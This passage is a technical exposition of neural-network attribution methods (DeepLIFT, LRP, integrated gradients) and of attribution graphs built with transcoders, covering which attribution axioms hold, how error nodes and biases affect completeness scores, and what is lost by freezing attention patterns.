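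Functions that do not pass through zero cause a different problem for LRP. The sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has a derivative of at most 0.25, but at z = 0.01 its value is about 0.5, so the ratio s(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's credits then concentrate on a few inputs and no longer form a meaningful explanation.

### Two networks for one function

To show that DeepLIFT and LRP break implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks:

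F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 equals ReLU(x₁ − 1), so the outputs agree. If x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU in both networks receives an input of at most 0, so both outputs are 0. F and G therefore compute the same function, although they apply the threshold of 1 in different places. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

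DeepLIFT gives F and G different attributions. In F, the pre-activation of the outer unit moves from −1 to 1 while its output moves from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. This halves the credit of both inputs, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In G, the threshold is in the unit that takes x₁ as input. That unit's pre-activation moves from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3, and the outer unit's multiplier is 1. The credit of x₁ is then 3 × 2/3 = 2, and the credit of x₂ stays at −1.

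| Method | Credits of x₁ and x₂ in F | Credits of x₁ and x₂ in G |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| IG | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, epsilon rule with biases | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

The epsilon rule gives equal credits in this example, so the proof that LRP breaks implementation invariance works only for the version that leaves biases out of the denominator. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) nevertheless states that epsilon-LRP breaks the axiom, without making an exception for ReLU networks.

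The claim is true outside ReLU networks, where the same rule can produce credits of opposite sign for two networks that compute the same function. For example, s(x) and 1 − s(−x) are identical, and both equal 0.73 at x = 1. In a network that computes s(x) with a single sigmoid unit, x receives a credit of 0.73. In a network that computes 1 − s(−x), the hidden sigmoid has the value 0.27 and enters the output with a weight of −1, so x receives −0.27 and the bias receives 1.

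### Why ratios of finite changes depend on the network

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule. Multiplying derivatives along each path and adding up the paths gives the derivative of the whole function, however the network divides the computation into steps. They write that this fails for ratios of finite changes, and give an inequality for a function f that depends on g through an intermediate quantity h:

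Δf/Δg ≠ (Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δg)

Taken literally, this inequality is wrong. If each quantity is a single number and no denominator is zero, Δh cancels and the two sides are equal. The failure can occur only when at least two inputs meet at a unit. The ratio at that unit reflects their combined change, and the backward pass applies it to each input. In F, the threshold comes after x₁ and x₂ meet, so it reduces the credit of both. In G, it comes before they meet and reduces only the credit of x₁.

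Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the unit in G that takes x₁ as input switches on a third of the way, so its average slope is 2/3, which is also its DeepLIFT multiplier. The outer unit's pre-activation starts at 0, falls to −1/3, and rises to 1, so that unit is on only for the second half of the line. DeepLIFT gives it a multiplier of 1 because it uses only the endpoints, between which pre-activation and output both rise from 0 to 1. IG averages the slope of the whole network along the line and gets 1/2 for x₁. That slope is a product of the units' slopes, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

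The "chain rule for multipliers" in the 2017 DeepLIFT paper is consistent with this. It defines how multipliers combine, and the accompanying proof shows that the resulting credits add up to the right total. Credit can be divided in many ways that give the same total, and the network's structure determines which division DeepLIFT returns.

The dependence on structure also breaks sensitivity (b). Because F and G are always equal, a network that outputs F − G + x₃ computes x₃. At the input (3, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule give x₁ a credit of −0.5 and x₂ a credit of 0.5, although neither can affect the output. Symmetry preservation fails for a similar reason. Adding F(x₁, x₂/3) − G(x₁, x₂/3) to x₁ + x₂ doesn't change the function, so it is still symmetric, but at (3, 3) the methods give x₁ a credit of 2.5 and x₂ a credit of 3.5.

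These violations require a network in which two parts cancel exactly, which may be rare in trained networks. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when an architecture has more parameters than it needs, different initializations can lead training to different parameter values that compute the same function. The credits would then differ for reasons unrelated to what the network does.

### When the methods agree

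*Epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input in ReLU networks.* Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, as did Kindermans, Müller and colleagues in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). Ancona and colleagues derived it again from the ratio σ(z)/z. The proof works backward from the output. Suppose a unit's relevance equals its activation times the output's derivative with respect to that activation. This holds for the output unit itself. An active ReLU's activation equals its pre-activation, so the activation in its relevance cancels the pre-activation in the denominator of the rule. Each input to the unit then receives its own activation times the weight times the derivative, which is again activation times gradient. An inactive ReLU has no relevance and no gradient, so it passes nothing back under either method.

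The result depends on four conditions:

- The nonlinear functions are ReLUs. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, is also allowed.
- The denominators include the biases.
- ε is small enough to neglect.
- The output unit's relevance equals its value before any final sigmoid or softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities.

Shrikumar and colleagues state the result too broadly, for all piecewise linear activations. A unit clipped at 1 is piecewise linear, but above 1 its derivative is 0 while its ratio σ(z)/z stays positive. Sarpong and Commey restrict the equivalence to ReLU networks without biases, although the proofs allow biases as long as they receive relevance.

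Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinear function maps zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do. Ancona and colleagues prove this by observing that all reference activations are then zero, which makes the two methods' ratios identical.

In a ReLU network without biases, both equivalences hold and IG with a zero baseline gives the same credits as the other three methods, even though the function is not linear. Scaling the input by a positive number scales every activation by the same number, so no unit switches on or off along the straight line from zero to the input. Away from the kinks, the gradient is therefore constant along the line and equals its average. Biases make the methods differ in ReLU networks, as the one-ReLU example and the pair F and G illustrate.

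*All four methods give the same credits on a linear function with a zero baseline.* If F = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, each gives variable i the credit wᵢxᵢ, provided that LRP assigns the bias its own share. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments that grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the credits are 105,000 and 10,000. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, rank the investments the other way round because they measure the return on the next dollar rather than each investment's contribution to the existing capital.

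### Measurements on trained networks

Ancona and colleagues also measured how much the methods differ in practice. Their test, Sensitivity-n, takes a set of n input variables and compares the sum of their credits with the drop in output when all of them are set to zero. If the set contains every input variable, an exact match is completeness with a zero baseline. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets and computed the correlation between the two quantities, then averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset. The networks included handwritten-digit classifiers with four different nonlinear functions, two larger image classifiers, and two networks that judged whether film reviews were positive.

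IG and DeepLIFT gave very similar results on most of these tasks, so the average of the products of slopes was usually close to the product of the averages. They diverged on the LSTM used for the film reviews, a recurrent network that contains multiplications. LRP performed poorly with sigmoid and with softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), both of which output a positive value when their input is zero. On a shallow ReLU network for the same reviews, all methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n, which suggests that this network behaved almost linearly. But correlation does not depend on the scale of the credits, so a high value does not show that they add up to the right amount.

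No method in the comparison can pass this test exactly for every n on every network, because one number per variable cannot represent an effect that two variables produce only together. Ancona and colleagues state that all the methods pass for every n only if the model is linear. That condition is slightly too strict. ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is not linear, but every method passes on it with a zero baseline, because the combined effect of the two variables is the sum of their separate effects.

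### Methods against axioms

In the table, "no" means that at least one network violates the axiom. The DeepLIFT column refers to the Rescale rule, and the epsilon-LRP column assumes that ε is negligible and that the denominators include the biases. DeepLIFT and LRP depend on the network as well as the function, so for them linearity means that if two networks are combined by adding their outputs, the credits in the combined network are the sums of the credits in the original two.

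| | Gradient times input | IG | DeepLIFT | LRP, basic rule | Epsilon-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Zero, implied | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user | Zero at every unit, implied | Zero at every unit, implied |
| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes, without products | No; conserves F(x) instead | No; biases take a share |
| Sensitivity (a) | No | Yes | Yes, without products | No | No |
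| Sensitivity (b) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only in ReLU networks |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only in ReLU networks |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no denominator is zero | Yes |
| Symmetry preservation | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only in ReLU networks |
| Credit of x in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Undefined (0/0) | 0 |

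## Edges into a single feature: which axioms hold and why

An edge weight is an activation times a gradient, so it is gradient times input applied to features. That method does not satisfy completeness or sensitivity (a) for functions in general, but it satisfies both for the edges into a single feature because the feature's pre-activation in the local replacement model is an affine function of its sources (a weighted sum plus a constant).

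### Why the pre-activation is affine

Let r(ℓ) be the residual stream at all token positions before layer ℓ. Once the attention patterns and normalization denominators are fixed, the attention layer acts on the stream as a fixed matrix P(ℓ). The transcoder's reconstruction and the error term supply the MLP output m(ℓ):

r(ℓ+1) = (I + P(ℓ)) · r(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

m(ℓ) = Σₛ aₛ · decₛ(ℓ) + b_dec(ℓ) + err(ℓ)

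The proof takes three steps:

1. Before the first layer, the stream consists of the token embeddings.
2. If r(ℓ) is a weighted sum of embeddings, feature activations and error terms, plus a constant, then r(ℓ+1) has the same form. Multiplying by a fixed matrix preserves the form, and so does adding m(ℓ).
3. The target divides the stream by a fixed denominator, takes the dot product with its encoder vector and adds its encoder bias. These operations preserve the form too.

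The pre-activation is therefore h = Σₛ wₛaₛ + c, where c collects everything that no source supplies.

The proof treats each activation as a separate variable, so an edge measures only the direct effect of its source, with all other features held at their recorded values.

Affine functions are limited in what they can detect, and Ameisen and colleagues use this limit to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers. Suppose a feature reads two operands directly, so that its pre-activation h(a, b) is the sum of a term for a, a term for b, and a constant. Then h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4), as long as the attention patterns and denominators are the same for all four sums. If the feature is above its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be above it for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the operand features. The graphs contain intermediate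 features that supply the missing step, such as one that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9.

Because h is affine, all four attribution methods give the same edge from A to T when the baseline is zero:

| Method | Calculation | Credit of A |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| IG | (4 − 0) × 0.5, since the gradient is 0.5 all along the line | 2 |
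| DeepLIFT | Multiplier 0.5, times a difference of 4 | 2 |
| Epsilon-LRP, with the constant in the denominator | 3.5 × 2 / 3.5 | 2 |

A single backward pass thus gives the exact value of the integral that IG normally approximates with many passes. The basic LRP rule is the exception because it leaves the constant out of the denominator, giving A a credit of 3.5 × 2 / 4.5, or about 1.56.

### The axioms applied to T

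The edges into T satisfy *completeness*. They add up to 4.5, which is the difference between the pre-activation on the prompt (3.5) and the pre-activation when all four sources are zero (−1). The same holds for any affine function h, because the constant cancels in h(a) − h(0), leaving Σₛ wₛaₛ, the sum of the edges.

The sum can contain negative edges, so one source may receive more credit than the target's whole activation, and percentages of that activation cannot be read as shares of a whole. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) reports an example in GPT-2 small, involving a feature that is active inside square brackets. An earlier feature supplied 104.1%, 102.6% and 314.2% of its activation at three successive positions in a test string with nested brackets. At the last position, all the other inputs to the feature,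 including its bias, must have summed to −214.2%. Ge and colleagues traced most of this suppression to a feature for the closing bracket.

*Sensitivity (a).* The axiom covers only cases in which one variable differs from its baseline, which almost never happens on a real prompt. Affine functions have a stronger property that covers every case. Changing one source changes h by the same amount whatever the values of the other sources. Removing A from the state on the prompt lowers h from 3.5 to 1.5, and adding A to the all-zero state raises h from −1 to 1. Both are changes of 2, the value of A's edge.

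Because of this property, testing a single edge reveals little. Researchers usually test a graph by changing a feature in the original model and observing how later features respond. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention patterns frozen, such a test almost has to confirm a direct edge. It is guaranteed to do so when the intervention extends to the layer where the target reads the residual stream. The informative result is the effect on features further along, which depends on how the target and its successors respond.

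*Sensitivity (b).* If h does not depend on a source, the source's weight is zero and so is its edge. The weight can be zero because separate routes cancel. Suppose the residual stream contributes 0.3 to A's weight and attention heads contribute −0.3. A then sends 1.2 to T through the residual stream and −1.2 through the heads, so its edge is zero. The axiom requires a zero edge because changing A would not change h, but neither route appears in the graph.

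The converse does not hold: the inactive feature C has an edge of zero but a weight of −3.

Edges satisfy linearity, so a feature's edge into a weighted sum of targets is the same weighted sum of its edges into each target. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues lets users attribute the difference between two logits, which shows why the model preferred one word to another. If a feature has an edge of 3 into the logit for "Austin" and an edge of 1 into the logit for "Dallas", its edge into the difference is 2. A feature that promotes both words equally has an edge of 0. This calculation doesn't work for probabilities because the softmax function that produces them is nonlinear, so activation times gradient would no longer add up to the change in a word's probability.

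*Symmetry preservation.* If T has another source D with weight 2 and value 1, swapping the values of B and D never changes h, and both sources have an edge of 2. A also has an edge of 2 but a weight of only 0.5, so equal edges do not imply that two sources are interchangeable.

When the function is affine and the baseline is fixed, completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) determine every credit, so the Shapley value gives these same edges. Any remaining disagreement about an edge must be about the baseline, the constant or the choice of sources.

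### Where the constant goes

Ameisen and colleagues write that a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. Their displayed formula adds up the weights w, but they define an edge as A = aₛw, so they evidently mean the sum of the A values. For T, the weights add up to 0.5 and the edges to 4.5.

The corrected identity still requires the constant c to be zero. The equations for the cross-layer transcoder meet this condition because they contain no biases. If the underlying model adds no constants, h is zero when every source is zero, and completeness holds for h itself.

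The transcoders of Hanna and colleagues have the biases b_enc and b_dec, as do those that Hanna and Ameisen use for the Qwen-3 models. But the graphs that circuit-tracer produces have no nodes for biases, and the error node does not include b_dec, because the transcoder's reconstruction already does. The constant c therefore has no edge, and the edges into a feature add up to h − c, as they do for T. A library that subtracted only the features' contributions from the MLP output would put b_dec into the error node, so its error edges would differ from circuit-tracer's for the same model and transcoder.

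An omitted bias also affects a theorem of Ge and colleagues, which equates the output node's value with the sum of the attribution scores of all nodes without inputs. They removed the decoder bias from their transcoders to simplify circuit analysis but kept the encoder bias. The proof omits the encoder bias too, because it writes each activation as the ReLU of a weighted sum of its predecessors. Applied to T, with the four sources as the nodes without inputs, the theorem gives 4.5 instead of 3.5.

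An appendix to the same paper gives the decomposition needed to repair this. When an affine map Wx + b acts on a sum of several parts, each part contributes W times that part, and the bias contributes b. If a second layer follows, its matrix multiplies the first layer's bias, so the two biases contribute W₁b₂ and b₁ to the output. Treating biases as sources in this way gives T's constant a credit of −1, and the five credits then add up to 3.5. Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient method of 2019 applies the same principle to ReLU networks, giving each bias a credit equal to its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it.

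An attribution graph could include such bias credits with almost no extra computation, because the backward pass from a target already produces the gradient at every layer and token position. The dot product of that gradient with b_dec is the edge from a bias node, and b_enc is the target's own constant.

Whether to add these nodes depends on what the edges are supposed to explain. Completeness concerns the difference between two states, so a constant that is the same in both should receive no attribution. But a reader who wants to know why h is 3.5 also needs the −1. Moving the constant into the threshold correctly predicts whether T is active, since T is active when its edges add up to more than its threshold plus 1. It doesn't give the value that T passes on, which is 3.5, while the edges alone add up to 4.5.

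### Error nodes and exact sums

Error nodes are the reason that the sum comes out right on every prompt, however poor the transcoder is. Suppose that a worse transcoder lacks the feature B, or both A and B, while T's encoder stays the same. The missing contributions reappear in the error edge:

| Sources the transcoder finds | Edges from features | Edge from error | Sum | Share from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
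| A and B | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.89 |
| A only | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| Neither | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

All three versions satisfy completeness, so satisfying it does not show how much of T's input anyone has explained. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* treats the need for error nodes as a key limitation of the method because the match with the original model depends on terms that nobody can interpret.

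Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt, written in scrambled spelling and capitals ("TAhT SEaRChEs"), that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware. The model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the graph cannot show where the features behind the refusal got their input, even though the edges into those features still add up correctly.

The transcoder's average reconstruction error is only a rough guide to this problem, because the edge from an error node depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. A small error vector can supply much of h if it points along the target's encoder, and an error vector of any size supplies nothing if it is orthogonal to that encoder. For the largest transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, the normalized error was about 11.5% on the 18-layer research model, with an average of 88 active features per token, and about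 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235.

### The completeness and replacement scores

To measure how much of a graph comes from features, Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores with values between 0 and 1. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for whole conversations, defines them concisely:

- The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input edges that comes from features or embeddings rather than error nodes, averaged over nodes with each node weighted by its influence on the output.
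- The replacement score is the fraction of paths from embeddings to output logits that run entirely through features.

"Fraction" here refers to strength, not a count of edges or paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight, then scale the weights of the edges into each node so they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the logits. If there are several logits, they are weighted by their probabilities.

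The replacement score is also the probability that a random walk backward from the logit ends at an embedding. At each step, the walk chooses an incoming edge with a probability equal to its scaled weight. It stops when it reaches a node without inputs, which must be an embedding or an error node.

Suppose the output logit has an edge of 3 from T and one of 1 from an error node, and A and B have inputs only from embeddings. The walk moves from the logit to T with probability 3/4, and from T to A or B with probability 4/4.5. The replacement score is 3/4 × 4/4.5, or 0.67.

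The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that does not come from errors. The logit has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.75, T has a weight of 0.75 and a share of 0.89, and A and B each have a weight of 0.33 and a share of 1. The weighted average is 0.86. This is higher than the replacement score because the completeness score gives partial credit at every node, whereas a path counts towards the replacement score only if no error interrupts it.

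Neither score measures the axiom. If T gains two error nodes with edges of 5 and −5, the two edges cancel, so h stays at 3.5 and the edges still add up to 4.5. But the scores use absolute values, so the share of T's input that comes from features falls from 4/4.5 (0.89) to 4/14.5 (0.28). Biases without nodes don't enter either score, however large they are.

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for one example prompt, using transcoders with 10 million features for the 18-layer model:

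| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so errors supply about a fifth of the weighted inputs in both graphs. The large gap in the replacement scores probably comes from path length. On a different prompt, about capital cities, the average path from an embedding to the logit had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each step avoids errors with a probability equal to the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. Both are close to the published values, though the check is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

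Those scores describe more of the computation than a reader normally sees, because researchers prune graphs before they study them. Pruned nodes then count as errors. For a second example, a prompt that the model completes with an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give the cost of each pruning threshold, which is roughly the share of influence on the logits that the remaining nodes retain:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
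|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the weighted inputs come from errors or from nodes that the graph no longer shows. Hanna and colleagues use the same default of 0.8 for nodes in circuit-tracer and also drop the weakest edges. The edges drawn into a feature in a pruned graph therefore need not add up to h − c, although the full list of edges must.

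Scores from different projects are hard to compare because the models and prompts differ. Draye and colleagues report a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are higher than the values for the 18-layer model. Prompt length alone may also affect the scores. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose with conversation length across 300 test conversations, and the cause is still unknown.

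The website Neuronpedia, where users can build graphs with circuit-tracer, uses the same names for scores of a subgraph. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these scores count only features that a user has placed in a labelled group, so every ungrouped feature lowers them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately publish no scores for their simplified diagrams, which leave out parts that the model needs but a reader would find dull, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

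### Three meanings of completeness

Work on circuits uses the word in yet another sense. A circuit, in this literature, is a set of model components that together perform a task. Wang and colleagues studied one such task in GPT-2 small in 2022: completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". They required a complete circuit to contain all the components that the model uses for the task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives their formal version. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F a measure of performance on the task. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

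|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. Removing the same components from the circuit and from the whole model should leave the two performing equally well.

The test is meant to catch backup components. Suppose a model's performance is max(P, Q), where components P and Q both output 1. A circuit that contains only P performs as well as the whole model. But removing P from both drops the circuit's score to 0 and leaves the model's at 1, so the circuit is incomplete.

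| Meaning | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The axiom | Credits add up to the change from the baseline | Whether the credit goes to features or to errors |
| The graph score | None; it measures the weighted share of inputs from features and embeddings | Whether the original model uses those features in the same way |
| The circuit criterion | Removing the same parts affects circuit and model equally | How much credit each part should receive |

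A graph with a completeness score near zero can satisfy the axiom exactly, as the version of T with no known sources does. A high score does not show that a graph meets the circuit criterion, because the score is computed on one prompt with error terms and attention patterns held fixed, and it involves no removals.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) connects failures of the circuit criterion to the way inputs combine. It distinguishes AND, OR and ADDER gates, and recovers all three by both corrupting parts of a normal run and restoring parts of a corrupted one. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, corrupting one changes nothing, so a search that only corrupts will miss that input. Restoring either input in a corrupted run brings the output back. With an AND gate, corrupting one input switches the output off, but restoring only one input in a corrupted run does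 not switch it back on. T's pre-activation behaves as an adder. Removing A from the full state and adding A to the empty state both change h by 2, so either intervention recovers the edge.

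## Nonlinear parts of the model: freezing them or integrating over them

The edges into a feature add up to the right total only because researchers hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. In the original model, both depend on the residual stream. If the backward pass took derivatives through them, activation times gradient would still give every edge a value, but the values would no longer add up to that total.

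### A denominator, a product and an attention head

The simplest normalization is f(x) = w·x/|x|, which divides a weighted sum of the inputs by the length of the input vector. For x = (3, 4) and w = (2, 1), the length is 5 and f = 10/5 = 2. The derivative has one term for the numerator and one for the denominator:

∂f/∂xᵢ = wᵢ/|x| − (w·x)xᵢ/|x|³

The two derivatives are 0.16 and −0.12, so gradient times input gives credits of 0.48 and −0.48, which add up to 0. The sum is 0 for every x and w, because doubling all the inputs leaves f unchanged. If the denominator stays fixed at 5, f becomes a linear function with weights 0.4 and 0.2. The credits are then 1.2 and 0.8, which add up to 2.

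Freezing the normalization denominator matters most for the edges into a logit. The model normalizes the residual stream just before it computes the logits, so every contribution to a logit is divided by that denominator. Without freezing, the edges from all the parts of the stream into a logit would add up to about zero, however high the logit was.

A product causes the opposite error, doubling the total, as in the earlier DeepLIFT example. For y = pv with p = 2 and v = 3, each factor gets a credit of 6, so the credits add up to 2pv = 12. Holding p fixed gives v a credit of 6 and p a credit of 0, which add up to pv = 6.

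In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the doubling to Euler's theorem. If multiplying all the inputs by a positive number c multiplies the output by cᵏ, the gradient-times-input credits add up to k times the output. A product of two inputs has k = 2, and a linear function has k = 1. The normalization has k = 0, which is why its credits cancel.

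An attention head computes a product whose first factor, the attention weight, is a nonlinear function of the input. Suppose a single number describes each token, and a head at a token with u = 1 reads two earlier tokens with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0. The head's score for each earlier token is proportional to u times that token's number. Let the scores be 1.1 and 0. The softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.

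| Treatment of the attention weights | Credit of x₁ | Credit of u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, nothing frozen | 3.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Gradient times input, weights frozen | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |

In the first row, x₁ receives 3 for the content that the head copies and 0.8 for attracting attention, and u receives 0.8 for directing that attention. Freezing removes both 0.8 terms, and integration scales them down. Both methods make the attributions add up to the correct total again, but only integration attributes anything to u.

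Freezing restores completeness only for some baselines. Suppose the baseline differs from the input only in u, which is 0, while x₁ is already 4. Both scores are then 0, so the head weights the two tokens equally and outputs 2. Raising u to 1 raises the output to 3, yet u gets no credit, so completeness and sensitivity (a) both fail for the original head. In general, if F̃ is the frozen version of F, the credits add up to F(x) − F̃(x′). F̃ equals F at the input x but need not equal it at the baseline x′. With a zero baseline and no constants, both functions are zero at x′, so the frozen credits above add up to F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires.

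### The same rules in layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP researchers arrived at the same freezing method before attribution graphs existed. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified two parts of a transformer where gradient times input breaks conservation.

At an attention head, the total credit exceeds the correct amount by twice the covariance between the scores and the content the head reads, computed with the attention weights as probabilities. In the toy head that covariance is 0.8, so the surplus is 1.6. The covariance is doubled because the reading token and the token it reads each receive credit for the full effect of the score. Ali and colleagues state the equation for scores and inputs that average to zero, but it also holds for this head, where the averages are not zero.

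LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, passes on a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the credit, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, that fraction is about 1 in 100,000.

Their remedy is two LRP rules. One treats attention weights as constants, and the other does the same for the denominator in LayerNorm. Neither rule needs special code for the backward pass. A programmer detaches the two quantities, so that no gradient flows through them, and then runs ordinary gradient times input. Attribution graphs place the same stop-gradients on attention patterns and normalization denominators, and both methods let the mean in LayerNorm vary.

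The two methods differ at the MLP layers. In an attribution graph, the backward pass stops at every MLP output, where the transcoder's features and the error node are the sources. Ali and colleagues propagate credit from the model's output to the input tokens, so their backward pass goes through the MLPs, using the ordinary derivative. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that such early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and omitted the redistribution through the MLPs' activation functions.

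On two trained transformers, one for film reviews and one for images of digits, the sum of the credits was much closer to the output score with the two rules than without them. For the digit model, the sums from plain gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the output. With the rules, small mismatches remained, which Ali and colleagues attribute to biases that belong to no input. The edges of an attribution graph have the same mismatch when the transcoder has biases.

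Ali and colleagues also tested how well the credits rank input tokens. For text, they started with a sentence containing only "unknown" tokens, restored the real ones in order of credit, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better.

| Parts held constant | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
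| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Denominators | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain comes from freezing the denominators. Freezing attention alone adds little, and on IMDB it makes the ranking slightly worse. The sums that freezing attention restores are therefore a stronger reason to do it than these rankings.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, reject frozen attention because it sends no credit through the attention weights. Their rule gives half of the head's relevance to the weights and half to the content. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the scores, and splits each score's relevance equally between the query side (the token that reads) and the key side (the token it reads from). Halving at each product prevents the doubling, so p and v each receive 3. Attribution graphs do not use this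 rule.

For the softmax, the rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ))

where zᵢ is the score for token i and Aᵢ its attention weight. This is what gradient times input gives for a softmax, and it does not conserve relevance. If all the scores are equal, the values R(zᵢ) add up to zero, whatever the weights received. In the toy head, x₁ ends up with 1.7 and u with 0.2, so 1.1 of the output of 3 disappears. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, describe the rules as locally conservative, which is true of the halving but not of this step.

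You et al. show that the credits from the halving rule also depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 4, their product is 24. A network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ gives the inputs credits of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline gives each input 8 in both networks. In linear attention, a variant without a softmax, the program can multiply the three matrices in either order. On small digit classifiers that use linear attention, the two orders gave credits that were not fully correlated.

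They then compared both treatments of attention with the effect of removing each input on its own. In BERT, a language model they had tuned to classify film reviews, the credits from frozen attention correlated better with these effects than the credits from Achtibat and colleagues' rules. The advantage came from the middle and late layers, while passing credit through attention could help in the early ones. Achtibat and colleagues' rules did better on a test that inserts or deletes inputs in order of credit, so the choice between the two depends partly on what the credits are for.

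### Where the model looks

Freezing an attention head holds its attention pattern constant. The graph then shows what information the head moves from one token to another, but assigns no attribution to the features that determined where the head attends. This omission can be minor, but in some cases the role of those features is all the reader wants to know.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses this prompt to show what is missing from the original attribution graph. The graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit at the end, so it explains the output by some heads attending to "Sally". The second "Aunt" must have helped direct those heads there, since it is the final word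 of the prompt and the model has to produce a name that goes with it, but the graph does not include this contribution.

The problem is worse for the multiple-choice prompt. The question is what year World War II ended, the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the prompt stops just before the letter of the answer. The model answers "B". The graph has an edge from "B" features on the letter B to the "B" logit, but heads could copy the letter A or C just as well. Whatever marks 1945 as correct makes heads attend to option B instead of the others, and the graph shows none of this.

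Ameisen and colleagues suspected the same cause in an acronym example. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They hypothesized that the word acts mainly on attention patterns.

These graphs satisfy sensitivity (a) for the local replacement model but violate it for the original model, where u in the toy head can change the output from 2 to 3 and still get no credit. Arora and colleagues, who also freeze attention, argue that their method satisfies completeness and therefore sensitivity, but this argument holds only for the frozen model.

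### Credit for pairs of features

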